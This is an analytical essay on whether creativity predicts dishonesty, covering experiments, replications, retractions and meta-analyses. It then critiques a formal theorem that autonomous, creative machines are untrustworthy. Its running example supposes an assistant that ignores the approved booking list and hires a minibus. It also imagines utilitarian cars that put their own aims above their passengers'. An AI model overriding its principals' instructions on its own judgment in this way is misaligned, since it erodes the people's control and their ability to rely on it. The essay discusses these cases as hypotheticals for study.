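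In Experiment 2, Gino and Ariely tried to show that creativity causes cheating. They had 111 students form sentences from jumbled words. For about half of the students, 12 of the 20 sentences contained a word such as "original" or "imagination", which was meant to prime them, or put them in a creative frame of mind. Among the primed students, 49 per cent then overstated their scores on the number grids, compared with 27 per cent of the others. On average, the primed students claimed 2.71 extra grids and the others 1.09, which gives a *d* of about 0.62.

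### Whether creativity supplies excuses

Gino and Ariely explain the link much as Ariely's book does. They argue that people cheat only as much as they can excuse to themselves, and that creative people are better at thinking of excuses.

To test this, they varied how much of an excuse the situation provided. In Experiment 3, 145 people rolled a die in private and earned between $1 and $6 depending on the number they reported. Some rolled only once. Others rolled several more times, supposedly to check that the die was fair, but still had to report the first roll. The extra rolls make lying easier to excuse, because someone who rolls a six on the third try can report a number they actually rolled. If creative people come up with their own excuses, creativity should make the most difference to lying among people who rolled only once and had no such excuse.

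The results fit this prediction. The creative prime raised the reported numbers among people who rolled once, but not significantly among those who rolled several times. Among the 159 people in Experiment 4, those who scored higher on the creativity questionnaires reported higher numbers in both conditions, but the link was stronger for people who rolled once (0.56) than for those who rolled several times (0.27).

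The evidence for this mechanism is weaker than the evidence for the link itself, because it depends on interactions that were only just significant. In Experiments 3 and 4, their *p*-values were 0.046 and about 0.043, against the usual threshold of 0.05. In Experiment 5, the creative prime increased cheating only among students who scored low on the questionnaires, and the interactions for cheating had *p*-values of 0.047 and 0.049.

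Whatever the true size of an effect, a test will give a *p*-value between 0.04 and 0.05 less than 4 per cent of the time, so three experiments in a row with such values are unusual. This can happen when researchers try several analyses and report only the significant ones, but it can also happen by chance. Choosing that range after seeing the results also makes the pattern look more unusual than it is.

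The results also conflict with Ariely's account of when creativity matters. The passage of his book reprinted in The Marginalian claims that it matters mostly when ambiguity leaves more room for justification, but in the die experiments it mattered most when there was less room. The dot task gives his account slight support. Scores on the creativity questionnaires correlated with choosing the better-paid side at 0.23 to 0.33 when it was hard to tell which side had more dots, and at 0.19 to 0.27 when it was obvious.

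If the book is right, the manager in the Lyon example could keep a creative assistant honest by writing clearer rules. But if the die experiments are right, the assistant's talent for excuses matters most when the rules are clear.

### Repeating the test with more people

*Creative thinking does not promote dishonesty* (Reis, Pfister and colleagues, 2023) reports a larger, preregistered experiment with 450 adults. Participants thought of a number from 1 to 8 and wrote it down before a random number appeared on the screen. They earned an extra £0.50 if they said the numbers matched. Nobody could check whether this was true, and lying required no ingenuity.

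They then spent about ten minutes on one of three tasks. One group listed unusual uses for a pen and a bottle, which calls for divergent thinking (coming up with many different ideas). A second group looked for a word that connects three others, such as "gold" for "fish", "mine" and "rush", which calls for convergent thinking (finding the one answer that fits). The third group sorted labels by a simple rule. Afterwards, everyone played the number game again.

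The published coefficients imply that about 27 per cent of people reported a match before the task and 48 per cent afterwards. By luck alone, 12.5 per cent of people should have a match. If *L* is the share of people without a match who lie, then

reported matches = 12.5% + 87.5% × *L*

so *L* rose from about 16 per cent to 41 per cent. Reis and colleagues express the change as an odds ratio of 2.58. The odds of an event are the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it doesn't, and here the odds of reporting a match became 2.58 times as high.

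That increase was about the same in all three groups. The coefficients imply that the creative tasks multiplied the odds of reporting a match by about 1.13 compared with the sorting task, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from about 0.63 to 2.03. This interval allows for a moderate effect in either direction, but it excludes the corresponding odds ratio of about 2.6 in Gino and Ariely's priming experiment.

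The comparison isn't exact because the cheating tasks and the methods of encouraging creativity differed. But some of the differences should have made an effect easier to find. Reis and colleagues compared creative thinking with a task meant to put people in a rule-following frame of mind, whereas Gino and Ariely compared it with neutral sentences. The number game also resembles a single roll of the die, the condition in which Gino and Ariely found that creativity mattered most. Many people lied, so the lack of a difference wasn't due to everyone being honest.

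One possible problem is that Reis and colleagues excluded people who did badly on their task, which removed 63 from the word-connection group but only 5 from the sorting group. They got similar results when they used the first 150 people in each group regardless of performance. They also point out that several studies in other fields using a sentence-scrambling prime like Gino and Ariely's failed to replicate the original findings.

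Reis and colleagues also measured creativity as a trait by asking people to list ten words as different from one another as possible. Scores did not predict reported matches. This evidence is weaker because only 414 people had a usable score, and a study needs about 780 people to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a correlation of 0.1.

The same data can also be used to test a more limited theory, that a creative personality affects unethical behaviour only when something activates it. *The Gray Side of Creativity* reports three studies on this theory. If the theory is right, word scores should have been linked to reported matches among people who had just done a creative task, but Reis and colleagues found no such link.

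### Excuses for honesty

Ścigała, Schild and Zettler (2020) tested the proposed mechanism itself in *Doing justice to creative justifications*. The study was a registered report, meaning that the journal reviewed the plan and agreed to publish before the researchers had any results. They gave 907 people a creativity test and three situations in which someone could behave unethically, such as receiving too much change in a shop. Participants wrote justifications for keeping the money or giving it back, and independent raters judged the quality of more than 20,000 answers.

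People who were more creative came up with more and better justifications, but the link was equally strong for ethical and unethical justifications. Zettler (2021), in *Are Creative People More Unethical?*, takes this as a reason to doubt that creative people are more likely to be unethical.

This result limits Gino and Ariely's theory but doesn't refute it. Someone who wants to keep the change needs a reason to keep it. They may be able to think of equally good reasons to return it, but that may make no difference if they never look for any. So the theory could still be right about people who are already tempted. Gino and Ariely acknowledge that they studied only situations designed to tempt people, and that creativity might help someone with other goals find reasons to do the right thing.

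On this view, the effect of creativity depends on what a person wants. Ścigała and colleagues found some support for this. People who scored higher on Honesty-Humility, a personality trait that includes sincerity and fairness, gave better justifications for ethical behaviour, and fewer and worse ones for unethical behaviour. *Are Creative Individuals Bad Apples?* (Keem, Shalley and colleagues, 2018) similarly proposes that creativity can help people disengage from their moral standards or imagine better ways of meeting them, depending on how important being moral is to their identity.

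Skill can also make dishonesty harder to excuse. Puntiroli, Kandul and colleagues (2025), in *Seeing Through the Fog*, argue that ambiguity helps people hide and justify dishonesty, and that the ability to resolve ambiguity makes people more honest. They studied ability at a task, not creativity, but the assistant who is good at finding a way round a rail strike may also be good at working out what the manager would have wanted, and so have less reason to claim that the instructions were unclear.

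### Thinking oneself creative

In a second registered report, also with about 1,000 people, Ścigała and colleagues compared four ways of measuring creativity. In two of them, people answered questionnaires about how creative they thought they were and what creative things they had done. In the other two, they took tests in which they had to come up with ideas.

In one cheating task, people who described themselves as more creative cheated slightly more, while people who did better on creativity tests cheated slightly less. The other cheating task, which Zettler thinks deserves less weight, showed no consistent link with either kind of measure. If creativity in general made people dishonest, the direction of the link shouldn't depend on how creativity is measured.

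Self-regard might explain the difference. *Relationships between the Dark Triad Personalities (Psychopathy, Narcissism, and Machiavellianism) and Creativity* (Aftermath: Surviving Psychopathy, 2022) summarises a meta-analysis by Lebuda, Figura and Karwowski on three traits associated with callousness and manipulation. All three were more strongly linked to self-reported creativity than to performance on creativity tests. Narcissists in particular tend to see themselves as creative and may want recognition for it. So a creativity questionnaire may partly measure vanity, and vain people may cheat more for reasons unrelated to creativity.

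All the creativity measures in Gino and Ariely's Experiment 1 were questionnaires, which may have measured vanity as well as creativity. They considered this problem in Experiment 4, where the link between self-described creativity and higher reported die rolls remained after they controlled for narcissism. People who described themselves as creative also did better on a word-connection test, so the questionnaires weren't measuring vanity alone. But the paper doesn't report whether people who did well on that test reported higher die rolls, which would have been a more direct check.

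Other work suggests that creativity could affect honesty through people's opinion of themselves. In *Creative, Rare, Entitled, and Dishonest*, Lynne Vincent and Maryam Kouchaki argue that people who regard their creativity as rare feel entitled to special treatment and behave more dishonestly, and that both effects weaken when creativity is common in their group. In *Effect of creativity on unethical behavior*, Shi and Xiao (2023) propose moral licensing as an explanation, in which people who feel they have earned moral credit allow themselves to behave worse later. In an experiment with 143 postgraduates, creativity increased this sense of credit.

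If the entitlement explanation is right, thinking they are special makes people less honest, whether or not they are creative. People in an office full of inventive colleagues might not feel special, so they might be no less honest than anyone else. The excuses theory predicts that they would be less honest, because having inventive colleagues doesn't make anyone worse at inventing excuses.

Not every study with an objective measure suggests that creative people are honest. *Norm, gender, and bribe-giving* describes a laboratory bribery game in which participants who performed more creatively gave larger bribes. The bribes were tokens, and some participants may not have thought that giving them was wrong.

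### Retractions

*Evil Genius? How Dishonesty Can Lead to Greater Creativity* (2014), by Gino and Scott Wiltermuth, reported five studies suggesting the reverse effect, that behaving dishonestly makes people more creative. *Psychological Science* withdrew the paper in July 2023 at Harvard's request, according to Fortune (2023). Reis and colleagues cite it as work that seemed to support the link between creativity and dishonesty until others identified its results as fraudulent. Data Colada's researchers say in their blog post *Data Falsificada (Part 3)* (2023) that, to the best of their knowledge, none of Gino's co-authors helped collect the data in question. Gino denies misconduct.

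Harvard's online repository lists Gino and Ariely's 2012 paper on creativity with no notice of retraction or concern, though a repository may not record a journal's decisions. The paper is not one of the five in which the Data Colada team has presented evidence of fraud, but the team writes in *Data Falsificada #5* (2026) that it believes many more of Gino's papers contain fabricated data.

Journals have also retracted two of Ariely's papers, according to Retraction Watch's *Procrastination study by Duke’s Dan Ariely retracted*. One was a different 2012 paper on dishonesty, which Gino co-wrote. The other was a 2002 paper on deadlines, which *Psychological Science* retracted in September 2026. Ariely has said that the data in the deadlines paper "cannot be trusted" and that it is unclear how this happened.

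In 2024, the *Journal of Marketing Research* issued an expression of concern about a third paper, a 2008 paper on dishonesty that Ariely co-wrote, citing doubts about whether its results replicate. This concern is more relevant to creativity because Gino and Ariely took their number-grid task from that paper, as well as the idea that people cheat only as far as they can still feel honest.

This is a reason to rely more on tests by other researchers, who have found much smaller effects or none. It does not show that the data in the creativity paper are wrong.

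### Pooling the results

*Creativity and unethicality* (Storme, Celik and Myszkowski, 2021) combined the results of 36 studies from 19 articles, with 6,783 participants. It found a weak positive link between creativity and unethical behaviour, according to Kara-Yakoubian (2022), in *More creative people tend to also be more unethical*. The link appeared in studies that measured unethical behaviour objectively, for example with a cheating task, but not in studies that asked people about their own misconduct, perhaps because people don't like to admit to it.

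In the meta-analysis, the link between creativity and dishonesty did not depend on how researchers measured creativity, but in Ścigała, Schild and Zettler's study, its direction changed with the measure. The meta-analysis covers more people, but its studies that use different measures also differ in other ways. Ścigała and colleagues gave the same people all the measures and the same cheating task, so their study better isolates the effect of the measure.

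Publication bias is a particular worry when an effect is this small. The 36 studies averaged about 188 participants, and in a study of that size a correlation has to reach about 0.14 to be statistically significant. If the true correlation is 0.1, only about 28 per cent of such studies will find a significant positive correlation, and all of those will overestimate the true value. If journals prefer significant results, the pooled figure will be too high.

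The meta-analysis also came out in November 2021, before the 2014 paper was withdrawn. Both that paper and the 2012 one appear to meet its criteria, which required measures or manipulations of creativity and unethical behaviour in adults. A rough calculation shows how much the 2012 paper could matter. Its survey and five experiments had 719 participants, about 11 per cent of the total. Suppose that their average correlation was 0.3 and that the pooled correlation was 0.1, which is Cohen's value for a small effect. If each participant counts equally, the correlation without the 2012 paper is

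(0.10 − 0.106 × 0.30) / 0.894 ≈ 0.08

If each study counts equally, the 2012 paper's six studies make up a sixth of the total, and removing them lowers the correlation to 0.06. The 2012 paper could therefore account for a fair part of the weak link, but probably not all of it. Removing the 2014 paper as well could lower the correlation further.

Another meta-analysis published in the same month, *In Bounds but Out of the Box* (2021), combined 278 results from 23 articles and found instead that more ethical behaviour went with more creativity. Both findings could be right if the studies counted different things as ethical. For example, people may have more ideas when their managers treat them fairly, even if the most inventive among them are slightly more willing to cheat on a laboratory task.

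### What a small correlation means

Suppose that creativity and dishonesty really do have a small positive correlation, and that both follow bell curves. If someone is more creative than the median person, the chance that they are also more dishonest than the median person is

chance = 1/2 + arcsin(*r*) / π

where the arcsine is in radians. To see why, write dishonesty as *r* times creativity plus √(1 − *r*²) times an unrelated influence, with each measured in standard deviations from its average. Plot people with creativity on one axis and the unrelated influence on the other. They form a circular cloud that is equally dense in every direction. People above the median on both traits fill a wedge with an angle of π/2 + arcsin(*r*), while people above the median on creativity fill a half-circle with an angle of π. Dividing the first angle by the second gives the formula.

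| Correlation | Chance that a more creative person is also more dishonest than the median |
|---|---|
| −0.10 | 46.8% |
| 0 | 50.0% |
| 0.06 | 51.9% |
| 0.08 | 52.5% |
| 0.10 | 53.2% |
| 0.51 | 67.0% |

Gino and Ariely's Experiment 1 found a correlation of 0.51 between creativity and dishonesty. If that held for people in general, two-thirds of the more creative half would be more dishonest than the median, and an employer might reasonably take notice. With a correlation of 0.1, the share would be only about 53%. If tested creativity has a slight negative correlation with cheating, as in one of Ścigała and colleagues' tasks, the more creative of two people is slightly more likely to be the more honest one.

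A small correlation can matter slightly more for rare, serious dishonesty. Suppose the most dishonest 10 per cent of assistants would pad a bill. With a correlation of 0.1, about 11.4 per cent of the more creative half would do it, compared with 8.6 per cent of the less creative half. A manager who refused to hire anyone from the more creative half would turn away almost eight assistants who would not pad a bill for every one who would.

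## The formal theorem that autonomous and creative machines are untrustworthy

Bringsjord and Govindarajulu derive their theorem from definitions, so if the proof is valid, the theorem holds even if every creative person is honest. It covers cases in which one agent asks another for help with a goal and the other agrees. If the helper is both autonomous and creative, an ideal observer will find it untrustworthy with respect to the requested action and the goal.

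The proof doesn't work as written, mainly because the observer knows too much to be unsure what the helper wants. A repaired version supports the weaker conclusion that an unpredictable helper deserves less trust to carry out a particular action. The same helper may deserve more trust to achieve the goal.

### The observer, the surprise and the oracle

The ideal observer comes from ethics, where some philosophers hold that an act is right if a perfectly informed and rational observer would regard it as right. Bringsjord and Govindarajulu use the observer to judge trust instead of morality. Their observer knows what every other agent believes, wants and intends, and also knows when an agent lacks a particular belief or desire. It knows everything that follows logically from what it knows directly, and forms no opinions on any other basis. Its one limitation is that it can't solve every case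 of a problem that no computer can solve in general.

Creativity here means theory-of-mind creativity, that is, surprising others. Bringsjord and Govindarajulu think that musical, literary and mathematical creativity all involve such surprise. Unlike the psychologists' definition, theirs doesn't require the result to be useful. The Lyon assistant would be creative in this sense if it unexpectedly hired a minibus, but also if it unexpectedly booked nothing.

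Autonomy is harder to define. Intuitively, an agent acts autonomously if it could have done something else, but Bringsjord and Govindarajulu leave the task of making this idea precise to others. They use what they call a "trick" from the theory of computation. In 1936, Alonzo Church and Alan Turing showed that no procedure can determine, for every statement of formal logic, whether it follows from given axioms. Problems like this, which no single procedure solves in every case, are called undecidable. To study them, mathematicians sometimes imagine an oracle, a device that simply gives the right answers. In the theorem, an autonomous action meets four conditions:

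- The agent performs the action if and only if it will bring the agent the most utility, which is a number for how much the agent values what happens.
- A formal theory, meaning a set of axioms and everything that follows from them, is enough to deduce how much utility the competing actions bring.
- Finding out which action is best is a version of Church and Turing's undecidable problem.
- Only an oracle can solve it.

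An artificial agent is a computer, so it can't solve the problem either. It would need an oracle to act autonomously. Nobody knows how to build one, so the theorem, taken literally, applies to no existing machine. Bringsjord and Govindarajulu call the oracle "a pretty decent stand-in" for the core of any fuller account of autonomy, so they probably mean it to represent any choice that outsiders can't predict.

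### What trusting someone involves

The theorem applies when one agent has enlisted another. In the Lyon example, the manager tells the assistant the goal, asks it to contribute an action that will help achieve the goal, and gets its agreement.

Bringsjord and Govindarajulu then adopt a condition on trust from the cognitive scientists Cristiano Castelfranchi and Rino Falcone. If the manager trusts the assistant to do something for the sake of a goal, the manager believes that the assistant wants to achieve the goal or help achieve it, and that it wants to do the action for that purpose.

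Any statement of the form "if P, then Q" implies its contrapositive, "if not Q, then not P". For example, if every dog is an animal, then anything that isn't an animal isn't a dog. In the same way, unless the manager believes both things about the assistant, the manager doesn't trust it. Bringsjord and Govindarajulu add that whoever doesn't trust an agent with an action and a goal finds it untrustworthy in that respect.

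Castelfranchi and Falcone (2000), in *Trust Is Much More than Subjective Probability*, give a fuller account. They reject the view, common in economics, that trusting people just means thinking they will probably cooperate. In their model, trust rests on seven beliefs:

- The trustee is able to do the action.
- The trustee will actually do it.
- The truster needs the trustee, or is at least better off relying on the trustee.
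- The truster will achieve the goal as a result.
- The trustee intends to do the action.
- The trustee's intention is stable.
- The trustee is confident of being able to do it.

Singh (2011), in *Trust as Dependence*, summarises their view more simply: the truster puts its plans in the trustee's hands.

The seven beliefs do not include a belief that the trustee wants the goal. A passenger can trust a taxi driver to get to the station without believing that the driver cares about the train, as long as the driver intends to go there. *Social Trust* (Castelfranchi and Falcone, 2001), the chapter that Bringsjord and Govindarajulu cite, associates an intention to adopt our goals with a "stronger form" of social trust. The theorem's condition may therefore be too demanding for everyday trust, although a driver who wants the fare does, in a sense, want to help.

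The last ingredient is a principle called TRANS, which is supposed to transfer a failure of trust between two agents to a third who is watching. According to TRANS, a rational third party will find the assistant untrustworthy if:

- it knows that the assistant's having both desires is "counterbalanced";
- it knows that the manager wouldn't trust the assistant without believing that it has both desires; and
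- it has no other rational basis for trusting the assistant.

Bringsjord and Govindarajulu define two propositions as counterbalanced when they are equally likely given what an agent knows. But if the assistant were 99 per cent likely to have each desire, the two propositions would be counterbalanced and there would be almost no reason for doubt. They presumably mean that the assistant is as likely to lack at least one of the desires as to have both.

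### The proof

In the Lyon example, the proof goes as follows:

1. The manager wants to get everyone to Lyon and has enlisted the assistant to book train seats. The assistant knows this, and knows that the manager expects the booking to succeed.
2. The assistant is creative, so it may want to surprise the manager about the booking.
3. The assistant is autonomous, so nobody can work out whether the surprise will happen. Only the oracle has the answer.
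4. By TRANS, the ideal observer finds the assistant untrustworthy with respect to booking the seats and getting everyone to Lyon.

TRANS is meant to transfer a failure of trust, but the manager in this proof hasn't failed to trust anyone, since the manager expects the booking to succeed. The verdict comes entirely from the observer's doubt, so the proof depends on whether the observer has any reason to doubt.

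Bringsjord and Govindarajulu describe their proof of the theorem as informal and say a computer can't check it. They did run three small simulations using some of its elements.

### Three simulations with blocks

The simulations take place in Blocks World, a traditional test setting in AI. Block 2 is on top of block 1, and Agent 1 wants block 3 on block 1 instead. Agent 1 knows that someone must first remove block 2, and Agent 2 knows that Agent 1 knows this. Agent 1 asks Agent 2 to remove block 2.

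A program called ShadowProver then tries to prove that Agent 2 will do so. To reason about beliefs and desires, it replaces statements about them with simpler ones and passes these to an ordinary proof-finding program. It repeats this until it finds a proof or runs out of possibilities.

| Simulation | What the observer has to go on | Can it prove that Agent 2 will help? | Does it trust Agent 2? |
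|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Agent 1 controls Agent 2 and has asked for help. Agent 2 believes that Agent 1 wants the goal and that removing block 2 is necessary. | Yes | Yes |
| 2 | The same, except that the observer has no information that Agent 2 believes the removal is necessary. | No | No |
| 3 | The observer can't prove, for any action, that Agent 1 expects Agent 2 to do it and that Agent 2 will do it. | No | No |

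Simulation 1 defines a non-autonomous agent as one that does what its controller asks when it meets the conditions in the table. But autonomy doesn't explain why the observer loses trust in Simulation 2. Agent 2 is no more autonomous than before, and the only change is that a piece of information about its beliefs is missing. The observer would also lose trust in a fully obedient robot that hadn't understood the task.

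The missing information is also hard to reconcile with the rest of the set-up. An ideal observer knows what every agent believes, so it must know whether Agent 2 thinks the removal is necessary. It is unclear, too, how Agent 2 could fail to think so. Nobody can know something false, so if Agent 2 knows that Agent 1 knows the removal is necessary, Agent 2 can infer that it is.

Bringsjord and Govindarajulu say that Simulation 3 mirrors the theorem more closely, but their description of it includes no wish to surprise anyone, no comparison of utilities and no oracle. The simulation shows that an observer who trusts only when it has a proof won't trust without one. ShadowProver handled all three problems in about 30 seconds on a 2011 laptop, so all three were computable.

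Proof is also a strange requirement for trust. Castelfranchi and Falcone write that trust is "never certainty", because the truster always accepts some risk. The only agent the observer trusts in these simulations is under another agent's control and certain to comply, so the observer hardly needs to trust it.

### What the observer already knows

TRANS applies only if the observer is unsure whether the assistant has the two desires. But an ideal observer knows every agent's desires. It knows if the assistant wants to get everyone to Lyon and wants to book the seats for that purpose, or if it secretly wants to strand everyone in Paris. The observer therefore always puts the chance that the assistant has both desires at 0 or 100 per cent, so TRANS never applies.

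The proof obscures this problem by switching between what the assistant wants, which is what TRANS concerns, and what it will *do*, which the oracle makes impossible to work out. For example, someone can be sure that a friend wants to help and still not know whether the friend will manage it.

Bringsjord and Govindarajulu could reply that the assistant has no settled desire until the oracle has answered. The observer would then know that the desire was missing and would not trust the assistant. But this reply implies that every autonomous agent is indifferent until the last moment, which is hard to reconcile with the assistant's agreement to help. If the agreement was sincere, the assistant already had some intention to book the seats. The proof never uses the agreement, although agreeing is part of being enlisted.

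### From "may" to 50 per cent

Even if the observer could be unsure, the proof would show only that a creative assistant *may* want to surprise the manager, not that it is as likely to let the manager down as to help. Suppose that the assistant wants to surprise the manager on one job in twenty, which is enough to make it creative, and that half of its surprises involve not booking the seats. The chance of a booking is then 97.5 per cent.

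The observer also can't get to 50 per cent just by treating unknown possibilities as equally likely. If the assistant might book the train, hire a minibus, hire a coach or do nothing, this method gives a 25 per cent chance that it books the train and a 75 per cent chance that everyone reaches Lyon.

A 50 per cent chance might be good enough anyway. In Bohnet and Zeckhauser's trust game, someone who cared only about average winnings needed only a 29 per cent chance. Castelfranchi and Falcone likewise argue that the decision to rely on someone depends on the risk and on how much risk the truster will accept. A rational observer might recommend an unreliable assistant for a cheap, reversible booking and a more reliable one for an expensive booking.

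### Undecidable problems with easy cases

The oracle is supposed to make the assistant's choice unpredictable, but undecidability is a property of a whole class of questions. No program can determine, for every program, whether it will eventually stop, yet it is easy to see that a program that prints "hello" and then ends will stop. Bringsjord and Govindarajulu accept this, and mention in a note that ShadowProver can solve particular problems from undecidable classes. They would need to show that the observer cannot predict this particular choice.

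Many choices plainly aren't. Suppose that the assistant gives 100 points to getting everyone to Lyon, and subtracts 1 point for every €20 it spends and 10 points for ignoring the approved list. The train costs €1,200 and the minibus €900:

train: 100 − 60 = 40

minibus: 100 − 45 − 10 = 45

The assistant hires the minibus, and an observer who knows its values can predict this. If the penalty for ignoring the list were 20 points, the minibus would score 35 and the assistant would book the train.

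The definition of autonomy makes the problem worse, because it assumes that a formal theory is enough to deduce the utilities. A deduction has a finite number of steps, so checking every possible deduction, shortest first, will eventually find any deduction that exists, and the search goes on forever only if there is none. If the theory settles every comparison between actions, the search always ends, so no oracle is needed.

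If the theory settles only some comparisons, an oracle may be necessary in general. But the ideal observer knows everything that follows from what it knows. So if it knows the assistant's theory, and the theory implies that booking the seats is best, the observer knows that the assistant will book them. The observer would be uncertain only about cases that the theory leaves open.

Bringsjord and Govindarajulu could avoid this by limiting the observer's time to think. That would be more realistic, since a manager may be unable to predict an assistant whose choices are computable in principle. But the theorem would then describe what is hard for a limited observer, and its conclusion about a machine could change if the observer had a faster computer.

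Rice's theorem, a better-known result about undecidability, doesn't obviously help either. According to the theorem, no program can determine, for every program, whether what that program computes has a given property, unless all programs have the property or none do. Fox (2024) finds that the theorem can't in general be used to settle whether an arbitrary machine has a given trait. Anyone who thinks trustworthiness is undecidable therefore needs a separate argument, and would still have to account for machines whose trustworthiness is easy to judge.

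If the oracle did make the choice unpredictable, the proof would show that autonomy alone makes a machine untrustworthy, and creativity would add nothing. An autonomous assistant with no wish to surprise anyone would still book the seats only if that brought it the most utility, and the observer still couldn't find out whether booking them did.

### Not trusted and untrustworthy

The theorem counts any lack of trust as untrustworthiness, but Castelfranchi and Falcone see distrust as more than a low estimate of someone's chances of cooperating, because it involves suspicion and a negative judgement of the person. Their later work with Lorini, *A non-reductionist Approach to Trust*, discusses distrust, mistrust and lack of trust as concepts to formalise.

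The theorem's conclusion depends heavily on its definition, since a matching argument reaches the opposite conclusion. Suppose that distrusting the assistant requires believing that it lacks at least one of the two desires. An observer who thinks this is at most 50% likely doesn't believe it, and so doesn't distrust the assistant. If we also stipulate that anyone who doesn't distrust an agent finds it trustworthy, the same uncertainty implies that autonomous and creative agents are *trustworthy*.

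Neither stipulation is a good one. An observer in this position should suspend judgement.

### Welcome surprises

The theorem also treats a wish to surprise as a threat to the goal. But in Blocks World, Agent 2 could remove block 2 as Agent 1 asked and then put block 3 on block 1 without being asked. This might surprise Agent 1, but Agent 2 would have done what it agreed to do and achieved the goal.

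The minibus is a less clear case, because the assistant achieved the goal without doing what the manager asked. The theorem is about trust with respect to both an action and a goal, so an observer could say that the assistant was untrustworthy about booking train seats for Lyon. Calling the assistant untrustworthy without mentioning the train seats would be misleading, because most people who send colleagues to a conference care more about whether they arrive than how.

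Castelfranchi and Falcone discuss "open delegation", in which the truster leaves choices and planning to the trustee. They think this is a mistake if the trustee isn't competent enough. But they also describe the opposite mistake, in which a truster with too little confidence specifies a task so closely that the trustee can't use its intelligence or local knowledge. An example would be an assistant that had to book from the list during a rail strike.

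### What the authors concede, and a repair

Bringsjord and Govindarajulu call their theorem "naïve" and expect sceptics to find its ingredients ad hoc. They acknowledge that other forms of creativity or definitions of autonomy might block the proof, although every form of creativity they know of involves some surprise. They invite others to test the idea in other formal systems. They still believe that autonomy, creativity and untrustworthiness have a deep conceptual connection, and that other systems would produce similar theorems.

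They also suspect that machines based on deep learning or reinforcement learning would be untrustworthy by nature. If so, neither autonomy nor creativity would be needed to explain why an observer shouldn't trust such machines.

The most promising repair is to return to Castelfranchi and Falcone's model and drop the condition about wanting the goal. They write that to trust an agent, one must believe that it will persist in its intention and is "not unpredictable by character". Creativity could plausibly undermine this belief. An ideal observer may know that the assistant now intends to book the seats but be unsure whether it will think of something better tomorrow.

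Castelfranchi and Falcone measure the degree of trust by multiplying how strongly the truster believes that the trustee has the opportunity, has the ability, intends to act and will persist:

trust = opportunity × ability × intention × persistence

They assume these are independent. The table applies the formula to two assistants, using invented figures. Intention is always 1, because the observer knows what both assistants intend. There is a 20 per cent chance that a strike stops the trains.

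| Trusted to | Assistant | Opportunity | Ability | Persistence | Degree of trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Book listed train seats | Ordinary | 0.80 | 0.95 | 0.99 | 0.75 |
| Book listed train seats | Creative | 0.80 | 0.95 | 0.70 | 0.53 |
| Get everyone to Lyon | Ordinary | 0.80 | 0.95 | 0.99 | 0.75 |
| Get everyone to Lyon | Creative | 0.98 | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.84 |

The creative assistant deserves less trust to book the seats, because it may change its plan. This is close to what Bringsjord and Govindarajulu wanted to prove, and showing it doesn't require an oracle or TRANS. But the creative assistant deserves *more* trust to get everyone to Lyon, because it can find a way around a strike. With different figures, the ordinary assistant could deserve more trust on both tasks.

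The repaired argument shows that unpredictability lowers trust that an agent will follow a plan, other things being equal, and that other things often aren't equal when the agent is resourceful. It therefore doesn't establish whether autonomous and creative agents in general are untrustworthy.

### Hooker's opposite conclusion

In *Truly Autonomous Machines Are Ethical*, Hooker (2018) argues that autonomy may be exactly what we want in a superintelligent machine. On this view, behaviour is autonomous when it can be explained both physically, in terms of biology or circuits and algorithms, and by the agent's reasons. A mosquito's bite and a hiccup have only physical explanations, whereas holding one's breath to stop the hiccups can also be explained by a reason.

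Hooker's argument that autonomous machines are ethical goes roughly as follows:

1. An action is behaviour that the agent's reasons can explain, and reasons can explain it only if they are coherent.
2. If certain reasons justify an action for me, they justify it for anyone in the same position.
3. Someone who lies merely because it is convenient must therefore accept that everyone should lie when it is convenient. But then nobody would believe the lies, and lying would be pointless.
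4. The liar's reasons are therefore incoherent, so the lie isn't an autonomous action.
5. Hooker argues that other unethical behaviour fails in similar ways, so a machine that acts autonomously acts ethically.

This conclusion is consistent with the theorem because the two arguments use different definitions of autonomy. Hooker imagines a household robot whose owner understands its programming and could deduce everything it will do, given enough time and computing power. Hooker still counts the robot as autonomous if its reasons also explain what it does. Bringsjord and Govindarajulu would not count its actions as autonomous, because predicting them doesn't require an oracle.

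A machine could be autonomous in both senses if it acted on coherent reasons but nobody could compute its choices. The theorem wouldn't necessarily apply to it, because TRANS requires the observer to have no other rational basis for trust. An observer who knew that the machine always acted ethically would have such a basis. If breaking a promise for convenience is incoherent in the same way as lying for convenience, the observer could expect the machine to keep its agreement unless it had a good reason not to.

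Even so, an ethical machine won't always do what its owner asks. When Hooker's robot leaves the dishes unwashed, it explains that it has rust in its joints and that a mechanic told it to stay away from water. The robot has behaved well, so its owner can trust its character without trusting it to wash the dishes.

Hooker's argument has a weakness much like the theorem's, because it depends mostly on a definition. People commonly explain bad behaviour by the reasons behind it. If the Lyon assistant chose a minibus firm because a cousin owns it, that motive explains the choice, whether or not everyone could act on it. Hooker would say the choice wasn't a real action. But then the manager has to find out whether the assistant is autonomous in Hooker's sense, which is no easier than finding out whether it is honest.

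Hooker defends autonomy as an aim, but doesn't claim that building autonomous machines would be safe, or that we should trust every machine that someone calls autonomous. Some of these machines, like some children, would turn out to be "clever scoundrels", and we would need safeguards against malfunctions. Our own preferences might also change and leave us with machines that work against us.

### Creative cars and later work

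In a related 2016 paper on self-driving cars, Bringsjord and a co-author argued that an intelligent car must be creative and that a creative car must be autonomous. They also argued that carmakers will end up making such cars powerful, meaning able to do great good or harm. They concluded that carmakers should hire logicians to build ethical limits into the cars' operating systems.

They have in mind the creativity of MacGyver, a resourceful television hero who escapes danger by using objects in ways their designers never intended. They imagine a robot that has to light a bulb when the wiring has a gap and the only tool is a screwdriver. They would not call the robot intelligent if it never thought of bridging the gap with the metal screwdriver and failed every similar test. They also describe how Bringsjord once got down an icy hill by steering into the kerb and snowbank about every fifteen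 feet to slow down.

They argue that this kind of creativity implies autonomy because the car's solutions go beyond what its designers could have anticipated, and because the car could have done something else. They also suggest measuring autonomy by Kolmogorov complexity, which is the length of the shortest program that would reproduce the car's behaviour. Resourceful driving needs a longer program than steady motorway driving, which is repetitive. But a car that swerved at random would score even higher, so this measures irregularity better than it measures self-direction.

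In this argument, surprise is mostly an advantage. A passenger on the icy hill would be glad to have a car that could improvise, and its designers could understand its solution afterwards even if they hadn't foreseen it. Autonomy doesn't require an oracle either. So although the two arguments use the same words, the conclusion about cars can't support the theorem.

The paper on cars suggests another way a machine could fail the person relying on it. Suppose engineers make cars follow act utilitarianism, the view that one should always do whatever produces the most good overall. A large network of such cars would constantly find ways to do more good than taking someone to work. An ideal observer who knew a car's aims wouldn't trust it to get its passenger there on time, even if it didn't aim to surprise anyone or make uncomputable choices. But the problem would lie in the car's aims, and a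 car with the same aims but no creativity would have it too.

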